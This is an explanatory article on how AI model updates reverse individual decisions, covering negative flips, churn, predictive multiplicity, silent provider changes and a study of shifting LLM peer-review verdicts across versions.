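# Decision consistency across AI model updates and versions

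## What a model update is and how it can reverse a decision

An AI model update replaces one trained model with another that does the same job. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use such models to decide, or help staff decide, whether to grant a loan, which scan needs a second look, or whose benefit claim succeeds. The new model usually makes fewer mistakes than the old one, but it also decides some cases differently and gets some wrong that the old model got right.

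Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give examples from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Average accuracy across their tests rose by 4 percentage points from the older generation to the newer. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model correctly named the blue whale and the newer one named the howler monkey. Another question asked for the weekly income of a teacher who gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The older model correctly answered $7,425. The newer one answered $2,925, which counts only one weekday plus Saturday. Sheng and Lu picked these examples after the fact and worked with small models, so the examples show that such reversals happen but not how often.

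### Models, versions and thresholds

A model is a function that turns an input, such as an application form, into an output, such as a score. The output also depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the function, often billions of them. During training, a program goes through many examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs match the answers more often. A model version is one fixed set of trained parameters that an organisation has put into service, and an update replaces one version with another.

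*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a paper on how outsiders can detect such swaps, compares θ₀, the model's parameters on the day a user starts monitoring it, with θ₁, its parameters on a later day. The model has changed if and only if θ₀ ≠ θ₁. This is a strict test, since altering one parameter among billions counts as a change even if every decision stays the same. Decisions can also change while the parameters stay the same, for instance when an operator rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every request to a language model.

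Many models that make yes-or-no decisions first output a score between 0 and 1, and the organisation chooses the threshold, the score at which no turns into yes. A change in either the threshold or the score can reverse a decision. Suppose a benefits office approves applications that score 0.50 or more. Version 1 gives one applicant's file 0.53, and the office approves it. Version 2 gives the identical file 0.48, and the office refuses it. The eligibility rule and the applicant's circumstances are the same; only the model's parameters differ. The same shift of 0.05 would make no difference to somebody who scored 0.90. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) make this point about image classifiers that have to learn new categories, where a slight shift in the boundary is enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the margin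 between the winning answer and its rivals is small.

If the office retrains the model to handle self-employed applicants better, the result for this salaried applicant may also change, because the model uses the same parameters for every file. Fine-tuning is further training on a batch of new examples. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that it typically alters all of a model's parameters, and that fine-tuning a language model in one subject can change its answers in others.

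The error rate is the share of cases that a version decides wrongly. It does not show who bears the errors. A benefits office can refuse an eligible person or approve an ineligible one. If it raises the threshold for approval, it approves fewer ineligible people but refuses more eligible ones.

### Why organisations replace a version that works

Software engineers call it a regression when something that worked before an upgrade fails after it. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) write that companies update trained models only sporadically because of the risk of regressions, although researchers report better models all the time. For commercial language models, strong pressures to update now often outweigh this risk.

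One reason to update a model is that its data has changed. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes dataset shift, a mismatch between the data that a model learned from and the data that it now receives. This can happen when a hospital changes its record-keeping software and the same facts arrive in a different format. It can also happen when richer people move into the district and bring different illnesses, or when a celebrity falls ill with a rare condition and worried patients who would once have stayed at home come in for a test. A benefits office would have the same problem after redesigning its application form. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, and Hatherley distinguishes ways of organising this. Some organisations update occasionally, when somebody notices a fault. Others monitor performance constantly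 but still release updates one by one. Under continuous updating, organisations routinely feed new data back into the model, which would give the benefits office many version changes instead of one.

Another reason is a better architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that the parameters fit into. Old parameters often do not fit a new layout. In the Qwen pair that Sheng and Lu tested, the newer model's internal layers were wider (4,096 numbers against 3,584), so the older model's parameters could not simply carry over.

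An office that rents its model may have to replace version 1 even if that version suits it perfectly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI told customers who used the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 (a version frozen at that date) that access would end on 11 December, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol in its place. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Historically it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, and it says it does this because it needs the computing capacity for new ones.

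### Announced changes, silent changes and pinned versions

A customer who rents a model uses it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request names the model to use. How much the customer learns about an update depends largely on what happens to that name.

An announced version change normally comes with a new model name. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as new models on 17 November 2026, together with a migration guide. Customers switch by putting the new name in their requests, so they can test the new version first and choose when to switch.

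Sometimes a model's name stays the same while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI switched it to a different model four times between late June and late November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models work the same way, and Google emails customers two weeks before each switch. These changes are public, but an office that doesn't read the email sees nothing different in its own software.

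A bug fix can also reverse a decision. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. Both models kept their names, and their parameters may well have stayed the same because the fault was in how the system encoded images. Even so, an office that sends in scanned payslips could have got different decisions for the same payslip before and after the fix.

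An update is silent when the provider changes the model behind a name without telling anyone. To look for silent updates from outside, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) belonging to ten providers. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the next fragment of text. These probabilities vary even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent blocks of 24 readings and flagged a change only when the difference was far larger than normal for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and seven providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download and which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers wrote to some of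 the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, while Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly.

The figure of 37 is a rough guide. The method does not show whether a change came from new parameters, new serving software or different hardware, and a shift in the probabilities of what follows the letter "x" may not turn any approval into a refusal. The method also works only where the provider reveals those probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded revealed them, and GPT-6 Astra does not support the feature. The evidence establishes that served models change without notice, but not how often decisions about people change with them.

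*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes how a dishonest provider could save money by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. Two identical applicants might then get decisions from different models on the same afternoon. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because honest providers also use undocumented serving settings that change a model's output.

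A customer can partly protect itself by pinning, which means naming one fixed version in its requests and staying on it until it decides to move. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the parameters and configuration behind a model ID unchanged, and to releasing any updated version under a new ID. The commitment does not cover the systems around the model, such as safety classifiers and request-routing software, and Anthropic warns that changes to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers with standard deployments refuse automatic upgrades, accept each new default version, or move only when the current version expires. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. Customers choose separately for each deployment, so two branches of one benefits office could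 run different versions on the same day.

Pinning is also temporary. An Azure deployment with upgrades turned off stops working once Microsoft retires the version. A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same, either. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complained that a dated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had become worse, and a reply confirmed that Google had redirected that version to the current gemini-2.5-pro. An office that holds a copy of the parameters and runs the model on its own machines avoids these problems, though its model still becomes outdated as its applicants change.

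### The benefits office

In a hypothetical example, an office has 1,000 applications, and the rules settle who is eligible in every case, so each application has a right answer. Version 1 of the model decides 850 correctly and version 2 decides 900, so the update lowers the error rate from 15% to 10%.

| | Version 2 correct | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 correct | 810 | 40 | 850 |
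| Version 1 wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A flip occurs when the new version makes a different decision from the old version on the same input. Yan and colleagues call a change from correct to wrong a negative flip and a change from wrong to correct a positive flip. This update produces 40 negative flips, or 4% of all cases (their negative flip rate), and 90 positive flips. An official who saw only the two error rates could work out that the office makes 50 fewer mistakes, but not that 130 applications had switched between approval and refusal.

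The flips include both new refusals and new approvals. Of the 40 new errors, 30 are refusals of eligible people and 10 are approvals of ineligible people. Of the 90 corrections, 60 are approvals of eligible people and 30 are refusals of ineligible people.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by version 1, refused by version 2 | 30 (negative flips) | 30 (positive flips) | 60 |
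| Refused by version 1, approved by version 2 | 60 (positive flips) | 10 (negative flips) | 70 |

So far, both versions have been applied to the same files. Now suppose that the office decided all 1,000 under version 1, and that after the update each applicant is followed by another with identical details on the form. In Hatherley's medical example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. The system is then updated, and when a second patient arrives with the same symptoms and history, the doctor gets a different diagnosis. Hatherley points out that the second diagnosis isn't necessarily more correct just because it is more recent.

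In the benefits office, both people get the same decision in 870 pairs, including 60 pairs in which the decision is wrong for both. In the other 130 pairs, one person gets the benefit and the other does not.

The technical question is whether the office can avoid the 40 new errors while keeping the 90 corrections. Staying with version 1 would avoid all 40 errors but lose all 90 corrections. Using version 1 for only those 40 applications would be ideal, but a new application has no label showing which group it belongs to.

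It also raises the normative question of whether anyone in the 130 pairs has a complaint of unequal treatment. If version 2 refuses an eligible woman, she can complain that the office got her case wrong. It is less clear that she has a second complaint because her counterpart got the money a month earlier. In 60 other pairs, the earlier applicant was wrongly refused, and the improved model correctly approves the later one. In 30 more, the model correctly refuses an ineligible person after an identical person was approved by mistake. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike seems to count against all of these outcomes, and it is hard to see how an office could correct an error without producing some of them.

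## Measuring reversed decisions and why better models still produce them

In any update, as in the benefits office's, the change in the error rate reflects only the difference between the corrections and the new mistakes. Version 1's errors are the cases that both versions get wrong plus those that only version 1 gets wrong, which are the positive flips. Version 2's errors are the same shared cases plus the negative flips. Subtracting version 1's errors from version 2's removes the shared cases and leaves

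new error rate − old error rate = NFR − positive flip rate

where NFR is the negative flip rate. For the office, 10% − 15% = 4% − 9%. The error rates fix the gap between the two kinds of flip but not how many there are of each. Version 2 could have produced no negative flips and 50 positive ones, or 100 negative and 150 positive, with exactly the same error rates. The share of applications that change hands could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

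The share of decisions that change in an update can vary widely even when both models are good. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) compare a model that is 90% accurate with a replacement that is 91% accurate. If the replacement only corrects mistakes, 1% of decisions change, but if the two models never make a mistake on the same case, 19% change. Measuring the actual share requires running both versions on the same cases and comparing their decisions one by one.

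### Measures of reversal

Researchers count flips in several ways, and the results for one update can look very different.

| Measure | Calculation | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| NFR | negative flips ÷ all cases | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% |
| Conditional NFR | negative flips ÷ cases the old version got right | 40 ÷ 850 = 4.7% |
| Churn | all changed decisions ÷ all cases | 130 ÷ 1,000 = 13% |
| Relative NFR | NFR ÷ ((1 − old error) × new error) | 0.04 ÷ (0.85 × 0.10) = 47% |
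| Negative flip impact | NFR ÷ new error | 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 40% |

The conditional NFR is the risk that the new version wrongly decides a case that the old version would have decided correctly. Sheng and Lu use this measure and call it the NFR, so their figures are not comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, who divide by all cases. The two measures differ little for the office because version 1 was right 85% of the time. If the old model had been right only half the time, an NFR of 4% would be a conditional NFR of 8%. On one set of programming problems, the old models that Sheng and Lu tested solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that its old version had solved.

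The denominator of a reported regression rate is not always clear. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested language models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and took human assessors' grades as correct. They write that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. This wording suggests a conditional NFR, but their formal definition of a regression gives no denominator. Version 3.1 matched the human grade only about half the time, so if the 5.7% is a share of all passages, the newer version misgraded roughly a tenth of those that version 3.1 had graded correctly.

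Churn is practical to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The office could calculate it by running version 2 on last month's files. But 13% churn could mean 130 corrections or 130 new mistakes. Churn is the sum of the negative and positive flip rates when there are only two possible decisions, but with more than two it also includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

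Yan and colleagues introduced the relative NFR because a model that makes few errors cannot produce many negative flips, so the NFR alone is hard to compare across updates with different error rates. The relative NFR divides the actual NFR by the NFR expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Version 2 gets 10% of cases wrong, so if its errors were unrelated to version 1's, it would be expected to get 10% of version 1's 850 correct cases wrong, or 85. It actually gets 40 of them wrong, so the relative NFR is 47%. The figure is normally below 100% because models trained on similar data tend to get similar cases wrong.

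*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced negative flip impact, the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make. Of the office's 100 wrong decisions under version 2, 40 would have been right without the update, so the negative flip impact is 40%.

Two further scores measure what an update preserves. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines backward trust compatibility as the share of the old version's correct decisions that the new version also gets right. Bansal and colleagues had proposed the same score for people who work alongside a model and learn when to trust it. For the office it is 810 ÷ 850, or 95.3%, which is 100% minus the conditional NFR. Backward error compatibility is the share of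 the new version's errors that the old version also made. For the office it is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%, which is 100% minus the negative flip impact.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting both trust compatibility and error compatibility, because trust compatibility is nearly always high for accurate models. Suppose the old version gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 5 wrong, all of them cases that the old version had right. The new version is right on 985 of the 990 cases that the old one had right, so trust compatibility is 99.5%. Error compatibility is zero, because the old version made none of the new version's errors. A caseworker who had learned to double-check the 10 cases that the old version got wrong would miss all 5 new errors.

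### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Training a neural network normally starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Many different sets of parameters fit the examples about equally well, and the examples don't determine how a model should treat every unfamiliar case. Yan and colleagues point out that two training runs on the same data can end at parameters that are far apart. The two resulting models have about the same average error but make errors on different inputs.

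Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The copies had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. The researchers halved this figure to get a negative flip rate (NFR) of 5.2%. Equally accurate models have as many negative flips as positive ones, but they can also give different wrong answers to the same image. If some of the disagreements were of this kind, the NFR was below 5.2%.

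Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 cut the error rate substantially but still produced an NFR of about 3%. The table shows other updates that Yan and colleagues measured on the same kind of photographs before applying focal distillation, their training method for reducing flips. The last two columns follow from the first three by the formulas above.

| Change | Old error | New error | NFR | Positive flip rate | Relative NFR |
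|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network (ResNet-18), new random start | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 30.5% |
| Larger network (ResNet-50) | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Different design (DenseNet-161) | 30.2% | 22.9% | 4.0% | 11.4% | 25.3% |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% | 23.6% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |

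For the update with more images, Yan and colleagues report a relative NFR of 19.5%, which doesn't match their error rates. Moving to DenseNet-161 produced fewer negative flips than retraining the old network, but mostly because the new model made fewer errors overall. The relative NFR fell only from 30.5% to 25.3%. Doubling the number of categories had the worst result. The test used only images from the 500 original categories, and the new model could also mislabel each image as one of the 500 added categories.

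Starting both versions from the same parameters doesn't prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues took two models pretrained on general photographs, fine-tuned them on wildlife photographs, and measured an NFR of 7.8%.

Cai and colleagues found the same in programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They trained each program more than once, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices. The NFR was between 1.6% and 3.7%, depending on the program and on what they counted. For one program it was 3.7% of whole sentences but 1.6% of individual words, because a single wrong word makes the whole sentence wrong. The negative flip impact was higher for words, at 19% of wrong words compared with 10% of wrong sentences. If an office's model assessed income, residence and household size separately before reaching a decision,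 the office would also have to choose whether to count reversals in the separate assessments or in the final decision.

In another test, a larger language model replaced the one inside a program that interprets requests to a voice assistant. Accuracy on the parts of each request rose by less than 1 percentage point, and 29% of the errors after the change were ones the program had not made before.

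Simple models also reverse correct decisions. Srivastava and colleagues classified credit risk with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. They trained 25 pairs of models, each pair on identical data but with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, trust compatibility 94.5% and error compatibility 78.3%. On average, then, the second model in a pair got 5.5% of the first one's correct decisions wrong, and more than a fifth of its errors were new. Across all the pairs, about 800 of the 1,973 people in the test set, or 40.5%, had a correct decision reversed at least once. That number grew steeply over the first five pairs and then levelled off, which suggests that only a limited group of people is at risk and that chance decides which of them are affected each time.

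Most of these people had scores near the threshold, but the models were confident about some of them. Sheng and Lu likewise found that low confidence in the old model doesn't fully explain negative flips. Srivastava and colleagues also counted how often a model got a case right during training and then got it wrong again. This happened about three times as often for cases that later became negative flips as for cases that both models got right.

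### New data and old instructions

Real updates usually change the training data as well, and extra data can raise average accuracy while lowering it for particular kinds of case. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this with a model that reads printed and handwritten characters. They trained the old version on a small, clean set of examples. They trained the new one on five times as many, but swapped the labels of the letter "o" and the digit "0", and of the letters "i" and "l", at a rate of 25%. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital "Z" also fell, from 79% to 21%, although they had not changed its labels.

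The researchers then considered a finance department that feeds the recognized characters into a fraud filter, which looks for fake company names such as "Nlke". Assuming that the model's errors on separate letters are independent, they estimated that switching to the more accurate model would raise the chance of misreading that name from 55% to 86%, so the department would catch less fraud.

Checking accuracy separately for each possible answer would not always reveal such damage. In a test with film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues reversed the labels on some comedy reviews. When they reversed between 40% and 47% of them, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up about 60% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. The benefits office could have the same problem if it added unreliable past decisions on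 self-employed applicants to the training data. Version 2 might become more accurate for both eligible and ineligible applicants but less accurate for the self-employed. These experiments used artificial errors at high rates, so they show how such damage can stay hidden but not how common it is.

The prompt can also cause reversed decisions when an organisation tests it on one version of a language model and keeps it for the next. A model that is better in general may do worse with that prompt. Yu and colleagues kept their grading prompts fixed across successive models. With a prompt that asked for a grade directly, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection of passages. With a prompt that had the model first check the passage against a list of questions, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. Yu and colleagues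 attribute lost agreement to newer versions applying the criteria too strictly, giving one aspect too much weight, or matching keywords superficially.

### What predictive multiplicity means for individuals

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models decide individual cases differently. Researchers call the group of models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but conflicting accounts of one crime. The set contains every model whose error is at most a small margin ε above that of the best model. An organisation deploys one of these models, usually without knowing what the others would have decided.

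Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked whether disagreement among networks trained on the old data could predict which decisions an update would change. They trained several networks with different random seeds and marked the cases on which the networks disagreed. Then they updated the data and looked at which decisions changed. On credit data, the marked cases were 5.3% of the test sample but included 47% of the decisions that changed when the training data doubled. When the old version had been trained on 95% of the data, the marked cases included 85% of the changed decisions.

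Across three datasets covering census, credit and mortgage data and two types of network, the marked cases included 44–68% of the decisions that changed after large updates and 73–91% of those that changed after small ones. An organisation could therefore identify many vulnerable cases before the new version exists, but it would miss 32–56% of them for a large update. One network type was designed to estimate its own uncertainty, but this did not make its decisions more stable. Its models disagreed on 10–14% of cases, compared with 2–5% for the standard type.

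Since 2009, prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to help assess whether an inmate will reoffend, and their assessments inform decisions on parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

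Two models picked at random from the 78 agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, so replacing one with another would change about 9% of predictions on average. But the 9% would be different people depending on the two models, and only about 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. For the other 30%, roughly 560 people, at least one model predicted that they would reoffend and at least one that they wouldn't. Most of these people were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo stress that the agreement was much higher than the theoretical minimum for models with these error rates, even though the models weighted the facts about a person quite differently.

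One proposal is to give each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average of the original scoring models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to wrongly detain someone than to release someone who reoffends.

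Averaging the outputs of several models (an ensemble) also reduces disagreement. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still disagree about cases near the threshold. They also warn that models can all agree and still be wrong. Measures of churn would therefore miss the 60 applications that both of the office's versions get wrong.

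### Real change and sampling noise

A language model can reverse a decision without any update. It normally builds its answer by choosing each fragment of text at random, with more likely fragments chosen more often. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the chance that it gets the question right today and wrong tomorrow is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Anyone comparing the two answers would count a negative flip, even though the model version is the same.

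Researchers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which stops the model from freely picking less likely fragments. Yu and colleagues did this, but commercial services can still give different results because of how they process requests. The team therefore ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and agreement with human graders varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. This confirms that the changes in average accuracy were real, but it is weaker evidence about individual grades, because correct grades lost and gained between runs can cancel out, just as they do between versions.

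Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score improves after therapy. The patient may be better, or may have answered a little differently that day. In 1991 Jacobson and Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index (RCI), which divides the change in score by the variation expected from measurement error alone. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable, because chance should produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

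Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to language models, with a test question in place of the patient and repeated answers in place of the questionnaire. He put 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics to two pairs of small models, Llama 3 and 3.1 from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. Each model answered each question ten times, and its score on the question, p, was the share of correct answers. The index is

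RCI = (p_new − p_old) ÷ S_diff

where S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r) for each model. SD is the spread of scores across all the questions. The reliability, r, shows how closely one half of the ten answers matches the other half, and would be 1 if the halves always matched. For the Llama pair, S_diff was 0.085. If the old version answered a question correctly seven times out of ten and the new one five times, the index is −0.2 ÷ 0.085, or −2.4, which counts as a reliable deterioration. A fall from seven to six gives −1.2, which doesn't.

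Qwen's accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The newer version, Qwen 3, did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so 28% of the questions changed for a net gain of 52. On most of the other 72%, both versions were right every time or wrong every time. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but lost more questions than it gained in law. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but it did worse in physics. Cacioli's counts for Llama conflict, with 426 reliably changed questions in some places and 591 in others, so the Qwen figures are more trustworthy.

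The method is weaker for questions that a model gets right about half the time, because it uses one margin of error for all questions and answers to these vary far more than answers to easy or very hard ones. If both versions have a 50% chance of being right, their scores will differ by at least two in ten about half the time by luck alone, and the index will count this as reliable change. Cacioli reports that using separate margins for different levels of difficulty counted even more changes as reliable overall, but a small shift on a question with a success rate near 50% still deserves little weight.

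Many of the shifts were too large for chance to explain. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median shift was nine answers in ten. Cacioli also shuffled the old and new version labels and found that Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not exceed what shuffling could produce. But this test mainly checks whether changes lean in one direction, and a drop from ten correct answers to one is hard to attribute to chance.

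Some deterioration is predictable from the old scores. Llama 3 got 187 of the analysed questions right at least eight times in ten, and the update reliably worsened 105 of these and improved none. A very high score has little room to rise, and part of it may have been luck. Luck can also inflate a conditional NFR based on one random answer per version, because some of the old version's correct answers were lucky.

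Cacioli compared his results for Llama with those from the usual method, which takes one answer from each version at temperature zero. That method found flips on 329 questions, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change. (His abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but the 83 are about 5% of those.) The method also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. For example, a model that used to be right on a question nine times in ten and is now right six times in ten may still give the correct answer at temperature zero.

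For an applicant, though, a refusal has the same effect whether the probabilities shifted slightly or a lot. To separate the update's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, the office can run version 1 several times on the same files before testing version 2 and count how many decisions change. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90 in his tests.

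## Changed verdicts where there is no agreed correct answer

Counting negative flips requires knowing which decisions are correct. In the benefits office, the eligibility rules determine that. But suppose the office also runs a hardship fund from which staff may pay anyone in "serious need", and a model scores the requests. Version 1 approves a request from a man whose boiler has broken, and version 2 refuses an identical one. If the rules allow either answer, neither version has made a mistake. A case in which the rules permit more than one decision is a discretionary case, and the change between versions is a verdict shift rather than a negative or positive flip.

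The same problem arises when a model grades essays, reviews scientific papers or judges whether it is wrong to break a promise. The negative flip rate is undefined without an agreed correct answer, and collecting more cases doesn't change that.

Researchers often use a human's decision as the correct answer, which works only if humans mostly agree. Peer reviewers often don't. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, examined 36,464 papers that were submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, and had three public reviews each. The correlation between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two was only 0.20, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Which decisions counted as negative flips would therefore depend on which reviewer's ratings were treated as correct.

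Researchers can still measure churn, and three other measures show what kind of change has happened:

- The acceptance share is the percentage of cases that a version approves.
- Rank order is the order in which a version places the cases from weakest to strongest. A rank correlation shows how similar two versions' orders are.
- Turnover in the selected set matters when places are limited. If the hardship fund can pay 30 people out of 100, turnover is the share of version 1's 30 whom version 2 would not choose.

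These measures can give very different results for the same update. If version 2 scores every request 10 points lower, a fixed threshold produces fewer approvals, but the order and the top 30 stay the same. Another update might leave the number of approvals unchanged but change who is approved.

### Twenty models reviewing the same papers

Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions between 8 and 15 November 2026. By then human reviewers had written their initial reviews, but the conference had not decided which papers to accept. The timing mattered because some models have learned about older papers in training. Given only the titles of papers from the previous year's conference, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time.

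Each model received a paper's main text, without the authors' names, and the conference's review form, on which ratings of 1 and 2 favour rejection and 3 and 4 favour acceptance. All twenty models reviewed the same 24 papers, apart from a few exclusions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of them, compared with 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for Opus 4.8, 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5, released in September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 79%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 8%. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 29%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of these papers.

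Because 24 papers is a small sample, Guo registered a further test on randomly drawn submissions. A fall of at least 25 points would count as confirmation.

| Change | Papers | Old acceptance share | New acceptance share | Difference (95% interval) | Moved down | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | −52 points (−58 to −45) | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | −53 points (−65 to −40) | 32 | 0 |

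In six further comparisons of the same two pairs, the acceptance share fell by 43 to 79 percentage points, and again no paper moved up. But in an intermediate step, from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, three papers moved up and one moved down. The random samples came only from submissions with a public preprint, and these submissions had slightly higher human ratings than the rest.

Random variation between runs cannot explain falls of this size. Guo checked this by running each version again on the 24-paper sample, whereas Cacioli's study of test questions used the Reliable Change Index to separate real changes from noise. Between runs, the verdict switched between rejection and acceptance for one of 22 papers with Opus 4.6, one of 24 with Opus 5.5, five of 24 with Gemini 3.8 Flash (two to acceptance, three to rejection), and three of 24 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen (one to acceptance, two to rejection).

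The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the difference either. Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate roughly the top 30% at 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, widening the gap to 79 points on the papers both reviewed.

### Swapping the critiques

A newer version might find more faults in a paper, or it might find the same faults and give a lower rating for them. To separate these possibilities, Guo removed every score and recommendation from the written reviews and had each version rate both its own critiques and the other version's, without seeing the papers. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions gave these acceptance shares:

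| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In the original reviews, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 58% of these papers and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 14%, a gap of −44 points. Guo splits this gap into three terms.

The critique term is the effect of replacing the old critiques with the new ones, averaged over the two raters, which is the average of 0 − 25 and 7 − 44, or −31 points. The scorer term is the effect of replacing the old rater with the new one, averaged over the two sets of critiques, which is the average of 44 − 25 and 7 − 0, or +13 points.

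Both versions were more favourable in their original reviews than when they rated their own critiques, by 58 − 25 = 33 points for Opus 4.6 and by 14 − 7 = 7 points for Opus 5.5. The verdict term is the difference between these gaps, 7 − 33 = −26. The three terms add up to −44 by construction.

The results for all three pairs, with every available Opus paper included, were as follows.

| Change | Papers | Gap | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
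|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |

For Opus and Gemini, much of the fall came from what the newer version wrote about the papers. Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 was the more lenient rater. But when Guo repeated the test on 22 papers and let the raters see the papers as well, Opus 5.5 became the harsher rater by 14 points. The scorer term therefore depends on what the rater can see and is not a fixed trait of a version.

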